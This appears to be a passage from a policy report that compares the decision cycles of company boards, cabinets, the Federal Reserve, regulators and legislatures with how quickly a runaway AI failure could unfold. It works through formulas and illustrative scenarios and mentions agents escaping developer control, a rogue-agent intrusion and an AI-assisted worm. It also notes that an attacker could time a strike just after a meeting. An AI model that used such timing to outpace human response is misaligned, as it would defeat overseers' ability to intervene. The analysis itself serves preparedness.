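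Boards do much of their work through committees. At S&P 500 companies, audit committees met 8.1 times on average, more often than the full boards, while compensation committees met 5.6 times and nominating committees 4.7 times. In Britain, risk committees met 6.1 times, but only about a fifth of companies had one. A committee shortens the wait for a decision only if it has the power to act and meets on different dates from the board; one that meets the day before the board and then reports to it saves only one day.

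An issue can also have to wait for a later meeting because the agenda is full, and a larger group tends to need longer for the same discussion. The average board has between ten and eleven members in both countries. As an illustration, if ten directors each speak for three minutes on every item, each item takes half an hour and a four-hour meeting has room for eight. With twenty directors, it would have room for four.

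### How long an event waits for a meeting

If a board holds eight evenly spaced meetings a year, the meetings are about 46 days apart. An event at a random moment therefore happens an average of 23 days before the next meeting. About one event in eight happens more than 40 days before it, and a failure that lasts 15 days has a one-in-three chance of still being under way when the board meets.

Uneven spacing makes the average wait longer, because more events fall in the long gaps. If $I$ is the length of a gap and $E$ means the average over all gaps, the mean wait is

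$$\frac{E[I^2]}{2\,E[I]}$$

If the eight meetings come in pairs, with gaps that alternate between 14 and 77 days, the average gap is still about 46 days. But 85% of events fall in a 77-day gap, where the average wait for the next meeting is 38.5 days. The other 15% fall in a 14-day gap, where the average wait is 7 days. The overall mean wait is about 34 days, compared with 23 if the meetings were evenly spaced.

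The same effect distorts averages across companies. The mean wait is 46 days at a company with four evenly spaced meetings a year and 18 days at one with ten, so the average for the two is 32 days. Calculating from their average of seven meetings would give only 26 days. The average wait for S&P 500 boards is therefore longer than the figure calculated from their average of 7.1 meetings a year.

The formula assumes that events happen at random times. An attacker who knew the timetable could strike just after a meeting, so the wait would be the full interval between meetings. The formula also applies only to scheduled meetings, since boards call unscheduled ones in response to events.

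### Cabinets

Cabinets usually meet far more often than boards. The British cabinet normally meets once a week while Parliament is sitting, and the French and German cabinets also meet weekly. Japan's normally meets on Tuesdays and Fridays. The US cabinet has no fixed timetable and takes no binding votes, because executive power belongs to the president.

With a meeting every week, the average wait for the next meeting is 3.5 days. Two meetings a week, with gaps of three and four days, reduce it to 1.8 days. If a weekly cabinet stopped for six weeks in the summer and nobody recalled it, the average wait over the year would rise from 3.5 to 5.5 days.

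A full cabinet often only confirms what ministers have already agreed. In Britain, cabinet committees settle many questions, and their decisions bind the whole government. Ministers also settle questions by letter, with one of them sending the others a proposal and a deadline for objections. Germany's cabinet can approve uncontroversial proposals by circulating them in writing. How long such decisions take depends more on consultation between departments and the deadline for replies than on the date of the next cabinet meeting. In an emergency, a smaller group of ministers and officials can meet within hours.

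### The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, has eight scheduled meetings in 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Meeting calendars, statements, and minutes (2021-2027)*. Its decisions are scheduled either 42 or 49 days apart, so an issue that arises on a random day would wait an average of 22.9 days for the next decision day.

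The wait for a rate decision is about to get longer. In October 2026 the Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, announced that the committee would use one of its eight meetings in 2027, and two meetings in 2028, to discuss long-term strategy without voting on rates. The Standard's *Fed's Warsh announces changes in how future FOMC meetings will go* quotes an analyst who expects the 2027 strategy meeting to be the one in October, which would leave 12 weeks between rate decisions. If he is right, the mean wait will be 27.7 days, compared with 26 if the seven rate-setting meetings were evenly spaced.

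| Body | Meetings a year | Average interval (days) | Mean wait (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 board, 2025 | 7.1 | 51 | 26 |
| Large UK board, scheduled meetings only | 7.5 | 49 | 24 |
| S&P 500 audit committee, 2025 | 8.1 | 45 | 23 |
| FOMC, 2026 | 8 | 45.5 | 22.9 |
| FOMC rate votes, 2027, if October has none | 7 | 52 | 27.7 |
| Cabinet that meets every week | 52 | 7 | 3.5 |

The board and audit committee rows assume even spacing and a company with the average number of meetings.

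But the chair or any three members of the committee can call an unscheduled meeting, according to Mint's *The Fed’s plan for fewer policy meetings could bring more market whiplash*. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog counted 184 meetings over 20 years, 30 of them unscheduled. The committee changed its policy target 54 times in that period, seven of them after unscheduled meetings. Mint counts only six emergency cuts in 36 years, which is hard to reconcile with the FRED Blog's count, but emergency changes are rare by either count.

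The busiest recent period was the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Federal Reserve's record for 2020 shows an unscheduled meeting on 2 March, 16 days before the next scheduled decision. The half-point interest rate cut announced the next day was the first change between scheduled meetings since 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A brief history of the Federal Reserve’s emergency rate shifts* (2020). The committee met again on Sunday 15 March and cancelled the meeting planned for that week. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2020) list 17 policymakers on the video call. The committee also voted three times that month without meeting, a procedure called a notation vote.

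Including those votes, the committee made formal decisions on five occasions in 30 days, although only one was scheduled. The outbreak had been in the news since January, when the committee held a regular meeting. Most of the delay before the first cut came from uncertainty about how badly the virus would affect the US economy, and evidently not from the time needed to call a meeting. An AI failure could cause a similar delay if its early signs looked like an ordinary software fault.

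### How long firms take over a decision

*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) is the best-known study of how long companies take to decide. Eisenhardt's team interviewed the top managers of eight US microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985 and reconstructed ten major decisions. They timed each decision from the first deliberate action, such as scheduling a meeting or seeking information, until the firm committed itself to act.

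| Firm | Decision | Months taken | Regular operations meetings a week | Managers interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triumph | Whether to change strategy | 1.5 | 3 | 7 |
| Triumph | Which product to make next | 1.5 | 3 | 7 |
| Forefront | Whether to develop a new product | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Zap | Whether to form an alliance or go public | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Promise | Whether to change strategy | 4 | 2 | 6 |
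| Omicron | Whether to change strategy | 12 | 2 | 9 |
| Omicron | Which new strategy to adopt | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Neutron | Whether to form an alliance | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| Alpha | Whether to develop an IBM-compatible product | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Presidential | Whether to develop a new product | 18 | 0 | 5 |

Eisenhardt gives averages of 2.8 months for the fast firms and 14 months for the slow ones. The ten figures in the table average 2.4 and 12 months, and she doesn't explain the difference. Either way, the slow firms took five times as long to decide.

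Fast firms held more operations meetings, but meeting often did not guarantee fast decisions. Omicron held as many each week as Forefront and Promise, yet its two decisions took 18 months in total. Group size does not explain the difference either. The last column roughly shows the size of each top team, because the researchers interviewed every member. The fast firms had six or seven managers, while two of the slow ones had only five. Eight firms are too few to show that size never matters, but differences of a few people seem to matter less than how the group works.

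The fast teams followed current figures on cash, orders and engineering progress, whereas Omicron spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends. The fast teams also considered several options at once. Zap negotiated with multiple possible partners while keeping bank loans, venture capital and a public share offering in reserve. When its first-choice partner withdrew, it quickly made a deal with the second. Presidential spent nine months on a single option, and when that failed, it needed another five months to find a new one.

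Disagreement can also slow a group down. Eisenhardt cites research by Mintzberg and colleagues on 25 major decisions, in which disagreements caused interruptions and delays. In the firms she studied, speed depended on whether the team had a way to resolve conflict, not on how much conflict there was. She also links fast decisions to better company performance, but her sample is too small to rule out the reverse, that companies in trouble find it harder to decide.

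These durations are a poor estimate of how long the same managers would take in an emergency. The decisions were about products, alliances and strategy, and most did not have to be made within hours. The durations also exclude the time before anyone took deliberate action and the time needed to carry out the decision, both of which are part of the decision cycle. The study is more useful as a reason not to assume that a decision will be made at the next meeting.

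Many decisions take more than one meeting. If a board that meets every 46 days hears about a problem at one meeting, discusses options at the next and approves a plan at the third, approval comes an average of 115 days after the problem arises. That is an average wait of 23 days for the first meeting plus two full intervals. A cabinet that meets weekly would need an average of 17.5 days for the same three steps. Both could decide faster by calling extra meetings.

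### Authority to act between meetings

One objection to using meeting intervals is that companies and governments keep working between meetings. Boards delegate most decisions to the chief executive, who delegates many of them further. Ministers hold legal powers that they can use without asking the cabinet. The FOMC decides what interest rate it wants but leaves the buying and selling of securities to others. In January 2008, the committee voted unanimously to renew its standing authorization for these trades and to have the New York Fed carry them out (Federal Reserve, 2008). Traders there can act on any working day without waiting six weeks for a vote.

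The interval between meetings is the wrong measure of delay for any action that somebody already has the authority to take, just as it is for actions covered by standing orders. If a company's head of security may disconnect a compromised server, the relevant delay is the time it takes to detect the problem, reach the person in charge and get an answer. The meeting interval is the right measure only for actions that the board has reserved for itself, and only if the board cannot or does not call a special meeting.

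The speed of a response therefore depends on which actions fall outside the delegated authority. The head of security might be free to disconnect one server but need the chief executive's approval to shut down the company's main product, and the chief executive might want the board's support before keeping it shut for a month. A failure that starts small could need decisions from all three as it grows. Each handover takes time, and each person may hesitate over a shutdown that would look foolish if the alarm proved false.

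An average delay over all incidents would hide the difference between those a manager can handle and those that must wait for the board. If a manager can handle nine incidents in ten within an hour and the tenth waits 23 days for the board, the mean delay is about 2.3 days, although no incident has a delay close to that. The tenth incident probably matters most for the decision-cycle claim, because boards tend to reserve the most costly and least reversible actions for themselves.

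Eisenhardt found no link between concentrated power and the speed of decisions; some autocratic chief executives were fast and others slow. At Alpha, one of the companies in the study, the chief executive worked alone on a single product idea for most of a year. When he presented it, his whole team opposed it. He eventually made the decision by himself, just before the annual planning conference.

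## How long regulators and legislatures take

Regulators can often respond to an incident with powers they already have. If they lack the necessary power, an agency has to write a rule or a legislature has to pass a law first. Studies of federal rules in the United States have found that they typically take between 13 months and four years. An ordinary European Union law takes 20 months on average from proposal to signature. No legislature following its normal procedure would pass a law during a failure that lasted a week, so the decision-cycle claim holds almost automatically for new legislation. These durations matter more for failures that last months, and for whether regulators will have the right powers before a failure starts.

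### Writing a federal rule

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the usual steps for making a rule in *Federal Rulemaking* (2026). An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, considers them and publishes a final version. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later, or at least 60 days later if it is a major rule, usually one that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) also reviews the proposed and final versions of significant rules.

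The law fixes the delay at the end of the rulemaking process but not the length of most other steps. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to accept comments but does not set how long they must do so. Executive Order 12866, from 1993, recommends at least 60 days in most cases. The order also gives OIRA 90 days to review a rule. The White House budget director can add 30 days, and the head of the agency can ask for more time. According to ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, reviews took 50 days on average between 1994 and 2011, and the yearly average never exceeded 62 days, though its report lists rules that had been under review for more than a year. Reviews now typically take about two and a half months, according to *A note on rule reviews at OMB* from CEI, a think tank that favours less regulation.

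If an agency allows 60 days for comments and OIRA reviews the proposed and final versions for 50 days each, these steps take 160 days. A 2009 GAO report found that 16 rules took about four years on average, so the comments and reviews would account for only about a tenth of the time. Agencies spend much of the rest on drafting and analysis, and they can also set a rule aside while they work on something else.

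Other studies give shorter times. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a finding by the campaign group Public Citizen that an economically significant rule takes about 2.5 years from its first appearance in the government's published agenda, and almost four years at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Rules took more than four years when the agency first published an "advance notice", an early request for views. But agencies may issue these notices mainly for complicated or contentious rules, so the notices themselves may not cause the delay.

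The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* puts the median time for a rulemaking at only 13 months. It argues that slow rulemaking is a problem at particular agencies rather than across the government. The agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid takes just over a year for its median rule, while the EPA's air pollution office typically takes 2.5 years for a significant one. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, completed only four rules in the period Cato studied, which took a decade on average.

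GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* found that OSHA's standards took more than seven years on average between 1981 and 2010, with a range from 15 months to 19 years. A GAO director told senators that a quarter took ten years or more, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. Officials and experts blamed additional procedural requirements, shifting priorities and the strict standard of review that courts apply to challenged rules. Cato adds that OSHA moves very deliberately because it expects strong opposition from industry. A binding rule on the most capable AI models would probably face strong opposition too, so 13 months looks optimistic.

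The studies differ partly because they cover different rules and start counting at different points. Whether they report a mean or a median also matters, because a few very slow rules can raise a mean a lot. One of the 16 rules GAO studied took nearly 14 years, while the other 15 averaged about three years and four months.

Agencies can issue a rule without first proposing it and taking comments if they have good cause, such as a public health emergency. GAO identified 128 major rules that agencies issued without a proposal in the 12 years to January 2025. Agencies published over 2,000 final rules of all sizes a year during that period.

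### From an investigation to an order

Enforcing existing rules can be much quicker, at least at first. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, ten days after ChatGPT exposed some users' details. The order was provisional, and the authority announced its final ruling in December 2024, almost 21 months later.

One case can't supply an average, but it shows why the time to "an order" is ambiguous. For the decision-cycle claim, the relevant order is the first one that could stop the harm. A study of completed investigations would more likely use the date of the final ruling, which would make the Italian authority look about 60 times slower.

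### Laws in the US Congress

A bill in Congress usually goes to a committee first, and both chambers must then approve identical text before it goes to the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the process is rarely predictable and many bills don't follow this sequence. Congress has no general deadline for any of these stages, except that a bill dies if it has not passed when the two-year Congress ends. The president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto a bill after Congress formally presents it to him. That presentation can add its own delay, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presenting Measures to the President for Approval* describes.

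Most bills never complete the legislative process. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* counts 19,315 measures introduced in the 2023–24 Congress, of which 275, or 1.4%, completed it. Legis1's *The 119th Congress* calls the 2023–24 Congress the least productive in modern American history. The next Congress had passed 101 laws after 534 days.

Older passage rates can look much higher because they measure something else. In the data from Brookings (2024), 23% of the bills introduced in the House in 1947–48 passed the House, whether or not they became law.

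Even the share of bills that become law is a poor guide to what Congress can do. The Center for Effective Lawmaking (2024) found that fewer bills now die on the Senate floor, because the text of many ends up in larger packages that do become law. A count of bills records these as failures. Some laws also change very little, and according to the Pew Research Center, 32% of the laws passed by the 2019–20 Congress were ceremonial. The same Congress passed 44% of its laws in its last two months, so how long a bill takes may depend more on how long before the final rush it was introduced than on how much work it needed.

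Hughes and Carlson (2015), in *How party polarization makes the legislative process even slower*, analysed more than 2,200 important bills from 1949 to 2010. Important bills took roughly 60 days longer to become law when one party held the presidency and the other controlled at least one chamber. The delay appeared only when the parties were at least moderately far apart in ideology.

One example of a slow law is the Affordable Care Act, which reformed health insurance. It took 187 days from introduction to signature, although the president's party controlled both chambers. This figure understates the time, because the debate had begun long before. The official introduction date is also that of an unrelated tax bill on home ownership for members of the armed forces. The Senate replaced that bill's text with the health insurance reform two months later.

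### Bills that never pass

An average over only enacted laws leaves out every bill that failed. Suppose members introduce four bills at the start of a 730-day Congress. One becomes law after 100 days, another after 300, and the other two die when the Congress ends. The enacted bills took 200 days on average, but two of the four had not become law after two years.

In *Divided Government and Delay in the Legislative Process*, the academic paper behind their article, Hughes and Carlson avoid this problem by including bills that never passed. They count the days until each bill passed or the Congress ended. Their statistical model then estimates a bill's chance of passing on a given day if it has not already passed. A failed bill therefore counts as unpassed for the whole period.

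How long California took to regulate frontier AI depends on whether you count an earlier bill that failed. The sponsor of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) introduced it in January 2025, and according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI* (2025), the governor signed it on 29 September, to take effect on 1 January 2026. The bill took less than nine months to be signed and less than a year to take effect. But it followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024, California took nearly two years to put such a law into force.

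In the UK, the government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, so most of its bills become law, while few bills from ordinary members do. A bill normally has to pass within the session in which it starts, often about a year, unless Parliament agrees to carry it over. The government introduced the Online Safety Act in March 2022, and it became law 19 months later, in October 2023. Companies' first safety duties under the act did not take effect until March 2025, three years after the bill was introduced, because the regulator, Ofcom, had to write codes of practice first.

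### The European Union

Most EU laws follow the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission proposes a text, and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, must approve it. Their negotiators usually settle differences in three-way meetings with the Commission, known as trilogues. There were 973 of these meetings between July 2019 and July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*.

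The two institutions completed 415 laws in that term, with the following average times from the Commission's proposal to signature:

| Group of laws | Average time |
|---|---|
| All 415 | 20 months |
| All except those that used Parliament's urgent procedure | 24 months |
| The 355 agreed at first reading | 17 months |
| Urgent ones agreed at first reading | 1.7 months |
| The 60 agreed at second reading | 39 months |

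Urgent laws, many of them about Brexit or COVID-19, lower the overall average by four months, so 24 months is the better figure for an ordinary law. Judging from the averages, roughly one law in six was urgent. A term with fewer crises could therefore have a higher overall average even if Parliament handled both urgent and ordinary laws as quickly as before.

The speed of the EU's ordinary legislative procedure (OLP) changed little over the last two parliamentary terms. The average time for laws agreed at first reading fell from 18 months to 17, and the average for those agreed at second reading stayed at 39 months, according to *Average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024) from the European Parliament's research service, EPRS.

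These figures also leave out proposals that failed or remained open. The Commission withdrew 43 proposals during the term. A 2016 proposal on coordinating social security was still open when the term ended, after the Council had twice rejected provisional agreements. A law requiring more women on company boards passed after the Council had blocked it for ten years. In July 2026, EPRS (2026) recorded Parliament's approval of new air passenger rights that the Council had delayed for over a decade. That law went to conciliation, a final stage of negotiation that, according to EPRS's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025), had fallen out of use years earlier.

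A very slow law barely affects an average over hundreds of laws. Adding one that took 12 years to the 415 laws would raise the mean by only about nine days, though a regulator that needed that law would still have to wait the full 12 years.

Averages calculated partway through a term understate how long laws take, because the slower proposals are still open and will enter the average later. EPRS (2026) reports that the number of laws adopted under the present Commission rose from 57 to 105 in the six months to September 2026. The Commission took office in December 2024, so none of its own proposals adopted by then could have taken more than about 21 months.

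Companies may not have to comply with a law until well after it is signed. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the EU institutions signed it 38 months later, in June 2024. It entered into force that August, but its obligations for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal.

### When an authority has to hear of an incident

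A regulator can't respond to an incident until it knows about it. Several recent laws set deadlines for AI developers to report serious incidents, although a regulator may hear sooner from a victim or the press.

SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, generally allows 72 hours.

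The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act's voluntary code of practice sets a deadline in days for each kind of harm.

| Law or code | Kind of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| California, SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
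| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting deadline is counted from when the developer learns of the incident, which may be long after it started. Suppose a failure begins in California on 1 March and the developer discovers it on 9 March. If nobody is in imminent danger, the report is due by 24 March, 23 days after the failure began. A two-week failure would be over by then. Under New York's law, the report would be due by 12 March, but neither deadline covers the eight days before discovery.

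The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent escaped its developer's control and deleted a company's files without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it, unless the incident met another part of the definition.

California's SB 53 doesn't require the state to respond to a report by any particular date. According to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature intended the reports to help the government monitor, assess and respond to dangerous capabilities. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that the attorney general can seek civil penalties, but a penalty would come too late to stop an incident under way. The public will learn less, and later, because the state will publish only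 anonymised summaries, once a year, beginning by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

The table below compares how long these procedures take with how often boards and cabinets meet. The time between meetings is only part of the time a decision takes, whereas most of the longer figures cover a whole procedure.

| Institution or procedure | Meeting interval or length | Source |
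|---|---|---|
| Cabinet that meets weekly | 7 days between meetings | Usual British, French and German practice |
| Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, 2026 | 45.5 days between meetings on average | Federal Reserve |
| S&P 500 board, 2025 | 51 days between meetings on average | Spencer Stuart |
| White House review of one version of a rule | Mean 50 days, 1994–2011 | ACUS |
| US federal rule | Median 13 months | Cato Institute |
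| US economically significant rule | About 2.5 years | Public Citizen, via Legal Planet |
| Sixteen US rules | Mean about 4 years, range about 1 to 14 | GAO |
| OSHA standard, 1981–2010 | Mean over 7 years, range 15 months to 19 years | GAO |
| US Congress, Affordable Care Act | 187 days | Hughes and Carlson |
| UK Parliament, Online Safety Act | 19 months | Dates of introduction and royal assent |
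| EU law, 2019–2024 | Mean 20 months, or 24 without urgent laws | European Parliament |

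## From speed ratios to a failure inside one decision cycle

A 46-day gap between board meetings is too long only if the failure is shorter. The quantities estimated so far combine into a rough duration for a failure:

$$T=\frac{W}{s\,N^{\lambda}}+D$$

$T$ is the wall-clock time from the start of the failure until it is too late to change the outcome much. $W$ is the amount of work in human hours, $s$ is the serial speed ratio, $N$ is the number of parallel copies, and $\lambda$ is the parallel exponent. $D$ is the time lost to delays that thinking cannot shorten, such as deliveries, long computing jobs and other people's replies.

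The institution's side is a sum of five stages:

$$C=t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{report}}+t_{\text{convene}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{act}}$$

The decision-cycle claim holds for a particular failure if $T<C$.

Together, the copies do $sN^{\lambda}$ hours of human work in one hour. A speed ratio measured on whole tasks already includes ordinary waiting, such as the time a test takes to run, so $D$ should contain only additional waits. Otherwise, the formula counts some waiting twice.

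### One case, three durations

As an illustration, suppose a failure has a work content of 40,000 hours, which is 20 years' work for one person, and 1,000 copies carry it out with no delays. The table shows results for three pairs of values for $s$ and $\lambda$. Its last column gives the chance that a failure starting on a random day ends before the next meeting of a board that meets every 46 days.

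| Case | $s$ | $\lambda$ | Human hours of work per hour | Duration | Over before the next meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 4 hours | 99.6% |
| Middle | 10 | 0.5 | 316 | 5.3 days | 89% |
| Slow | 3 | 0.3 | 24 | 70 days | 0% |

The fast case multiplies speed by the number of copies, which might be realistic for trying stolen passwords on thousands of separate accounts. In the middle case, each copy is just as quick, but duplicated work and coordination remove most of the advantage of having many copies, so the failure takes 32 times as long as in the fast case. The slow case uses a speed ratio from the bottom of the range calculated earlier for Ultrafast service and an exponent close to those implied by METR's figures for Anthropic. The board would meet at least once during the 70 days and would have about an even chance of meeting twice.

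The Bun port, a real project, offers a rough check. Up to 64 copies together worked about 23 times as fast as one engineer. If $\lambda=0.5$ holds from 64 copies to 1,000, the group becomes about four times faster, and 40,000 hours of work takes 19 days. With $\lambda=0.3$ it takes 32 days, and with $\lambda=1$ about 5 days. A failure could take longer than these figures suggest, because the port had an excellent test suite and a person correcting the agents. It could also take less time, since the copies seem to have spent much of the port waiting.

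### Delays that thinking cannot shorten

Adding a delay has very different effects on the three cases:

| Case | No delay | 1-day delay | 30-day delay | Over before the next meeting, with a 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 hours | 28 hours | 30 days | 34% |
| Middle | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 35 days | 23% |
| Slow | 70 days | 71 days | 100 days | 0% |

With a 30-day delay, the middle case takes only 17% longer than the fast one. If a failure depends on a long delivery or a slow experiment, most of the argument about output speed is therefore irrelevant.

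The formula adds the delay to the working time, as if the copies stopped and waited. If they can do all their other work during the delay, the duration is the longer of the two, and the middle case takes 30 days.

Running more copies can also shorten a delay that faster thinking cannot. Suppose an intruder needs one employee to answer an email, and replies arrive at random times after 24 hours on average. An intruder who writes to 100 employees will get the first reply after about 14 minutes on average, but if the plan needs all 100 replies, the last one will arrive after about five days on average.

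Ordinary business is a poor guide to $D$ because much of the delay there comes from waiting for permission. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process, and he worries that AI will jam that process with new candidates. Approval delays like these don't slow an agent that breaks into a network, because it acts without permission.

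### The five stages of a response

The next table gives two hypothetical responses to the same failure. In the first, the board waits an average of 23 days to deal with the problem at its next scheduled meeting. In the second, the company calls its directors together immediately.

| Stage | Scheduled response | Emergency response |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 2 days | 2 days |
| Reporting | 3 days | 6 hours |
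| Convening | 23 days | 12 hours |
| Deciding | 1 day | 3 hours |
| Acting | 1 day | 3 hours |
| Total | 30 days | 3 days |

In the fast case, the failure ends 44 hours before anyone notices it, so neither response helps. In the slow case, both responses finish at least 40 days before the failure ends. The outcome depends on how the board responds only in the middle case, where the emergency response finishes more than two days before the failure ends and the scheduled one finishes almost 25 days after.

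The emergency meeting removes nearly all the time spent convening, and noticing then accounts for two thirds of the remaining time. Halving the time it takes to notice would save another 24 hours, compared with 12 if the board could meet instantly.

Even an AI developer can be slow to notice what its own agents are doing. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, OpenAI detected unusual activity by its agents on 19 July 2026, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion the agents had caused. An institution also has to identify the cause of a failure correctly. When computer failures hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and JPMorgan Chase that November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigations pointed to a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug. False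 alarms like this make it harder to justify an emergency meeting about the next alarm.

The sum also assumes that a decision is equally good however quickly it is made. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and believed that the American government would have chosen a different and far riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours. A board can shorten its decision cycle by deliberating less, but it may then shut down the wrong system.

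### How much work fits into a cycle

No one has measured $W$ for a catastrophe. Researchers can't time a team causing a disaster the way they can time a programmer fixing a bug, and experts who list the steps of an attack may miss both obstacles and shortcuts.

The formula can instead give the largest work content that a group of copies could finish within a given cycle:

$$W_{\max}=s\,N^{\lambda}\,(C-D)$$

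The table applies this to 1,000 copies with no delays, using the same three pairs of $s$ and $\lambda$. One year is 2,000 hours of work.

| Decision cycle | Fast case | Middle case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 years' work | 2 months' work | 3 days' work |
| 3 days | 360 years' work | 11 years' work | 10 months' work |
| 30 days | 3,600 years' work | 114 years' work | 9 years' work |

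The question is then whether a particular failure would take more or less than, say, 11 years of skilled work. That is still hard to answer, but a security specialist could at least argue about it. For comparison, rebuilding gotree was estimated to take 80 to 680 hours of such work, and porting Bun about three years. A failure that took as much work as the Bun port would be complete before the 30-day cycle ended in all three cases. In the slow case, it would take over 10 days, so the three-day response would be in time.

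Work content depends on the method as well as the amount of damage. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) describes how researchers at the company Calif used AI models to help build a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It could take over accounts on the messaging service WeChat and move on to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking anything. Nearly all the work in such an attack goes into writing the worm, so reaching a million victims takes little more work than reaching a thousand. Multiplying the number of victims by the time a person would need to attack each one would greatly overestimate $W$.

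### Carrying the uncertainty through

Each case so far has used single values for $W$, $s$ and $N$. To see how uncertain the result is, suppose instead that the three are independent and lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Each has a 90% range, with a 5% chance of falling below it and the same chance of falling above. The exponent stays at 0.5 and there are no delays.

| Input | Central value | 90% range | Top divided by bottom | Effect on the duration |
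|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W$ | 40,000 hours | 4,000 to 400,000 hours | 100 | 100-fold |
| $s$ | 10 | 1.8 to 55 | 30 | 30-fold |
| $N$ | 1,000 | 37 to 27,000 | 750 | 27-fold |

All three ranges are illustrative. The range for $N$ spans a factor of 750, the same width as Epoch AI's interval for the number of digital workers OpenAI could run. That interval describes a company's whole capacity, not how many copies a failure would involve, so only its width is used here. The top of the range is close to the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform. Because of the exponent on $N$, a 750-fold change in $N$ changes the duration only by a factor of $\sqrt{750}$, or about 27.

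Multiplying the three effects would give a range of about 80,000-fold, but all three inputs are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction at once. If $R$ is the top of a range divided by the bottom, independent lognormal inputs combine as

$$\ln R_T=\sqrt{(\ln R_W)^2+(\ln R_s)^2+(\lambda\ln R_N)^2}$$

The three terms are 4.6, 3.4 and 3.3 before squaring. The square root of the sum of their squares is 6.6, which corresponds to a range of about 750-fold. This matches the range for $N$ by coincidence. The duration runs from about 5 hours to nearly 5 months, with a central value of 5.3 days.

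A single range hides how differently institutions fare. These are the chances, on the same illustrative inputs, that the failure is over before each kind of response is complete:

| Response | Length | Chance that the failure is over first |
|---|---|---|
| A duty engineer with authority to cut access | 1 hour | 1% |
| Emergency board meeting | 3 days | 39% |
| Scheduled board meeting | 30 days | 81% |
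| Board decision that takes three regular meetings | 115 days | 94% |
| Average EU law | 20 months | 99% |

The first and last rows hardly depend on the details, but the middle rows do. If the central value of $W$ were 400,000 hours instead of 40,000, the chance in the third row would fall from 81% to 39%. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows where the range for $W$ should be centred.

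Work content contributes most to the uncertainty. Knowing $W$ exactly would shrink the range for the duration from 750-fold to about 115-fold, while knowing $s$ exactly would shrink it only to 290-fold, and knowing $N$ exactly to 310-fold. Yet there are many published measurements of how fast models run and almost none of how much work a serious failure would take.

This ranking leaves out the exponent $\lambda$, which the calculation holds fixed. With 1,000 copies, raising $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.7 shortens the failure by a factor of 16. Raising it from 0.3 to 1 shortens it by a factor of 126, which is more than the whole range assumed for $W$. Giving $\lambda$ a 90% range of 0.3 to 0.7 widens the range for the duration to roughly 1,300-fold. If it is a serious possibility that work divides perfectly ($\lambda = 1$), the exponent probably belongs first in the ranking.

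A fixed delay has the opposite effect. If every version of the failure must include a 30-day wait, the duration runs from 30 days to about 174, only a sixfold range, even though the inputs are as uncertain as before.

### Inputs that move together

The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent, but some clearly aren't. On a fixed set of chips, running each copy faster means running fewer copies, so $s$ and $N$ are negatively correlated. Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote that its count of digital workers glosses over how fast the systems run. If the logarithms of $s$ and $N$ have a correlation of −0.5, the range for the duration narrows from 750-fold to about 300-fold.

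The correlation could also be positive if the main uncertainty is how good the hardware will be in two years. Better hardware would allow more copies and faster ones, so $s$ and $N$ would rise together. A correlation of +0.5 would widen the range to about 1,700-fold. The sign therefore depends on whether the estimate is for a particular data centre today or an unspecified one in the future.

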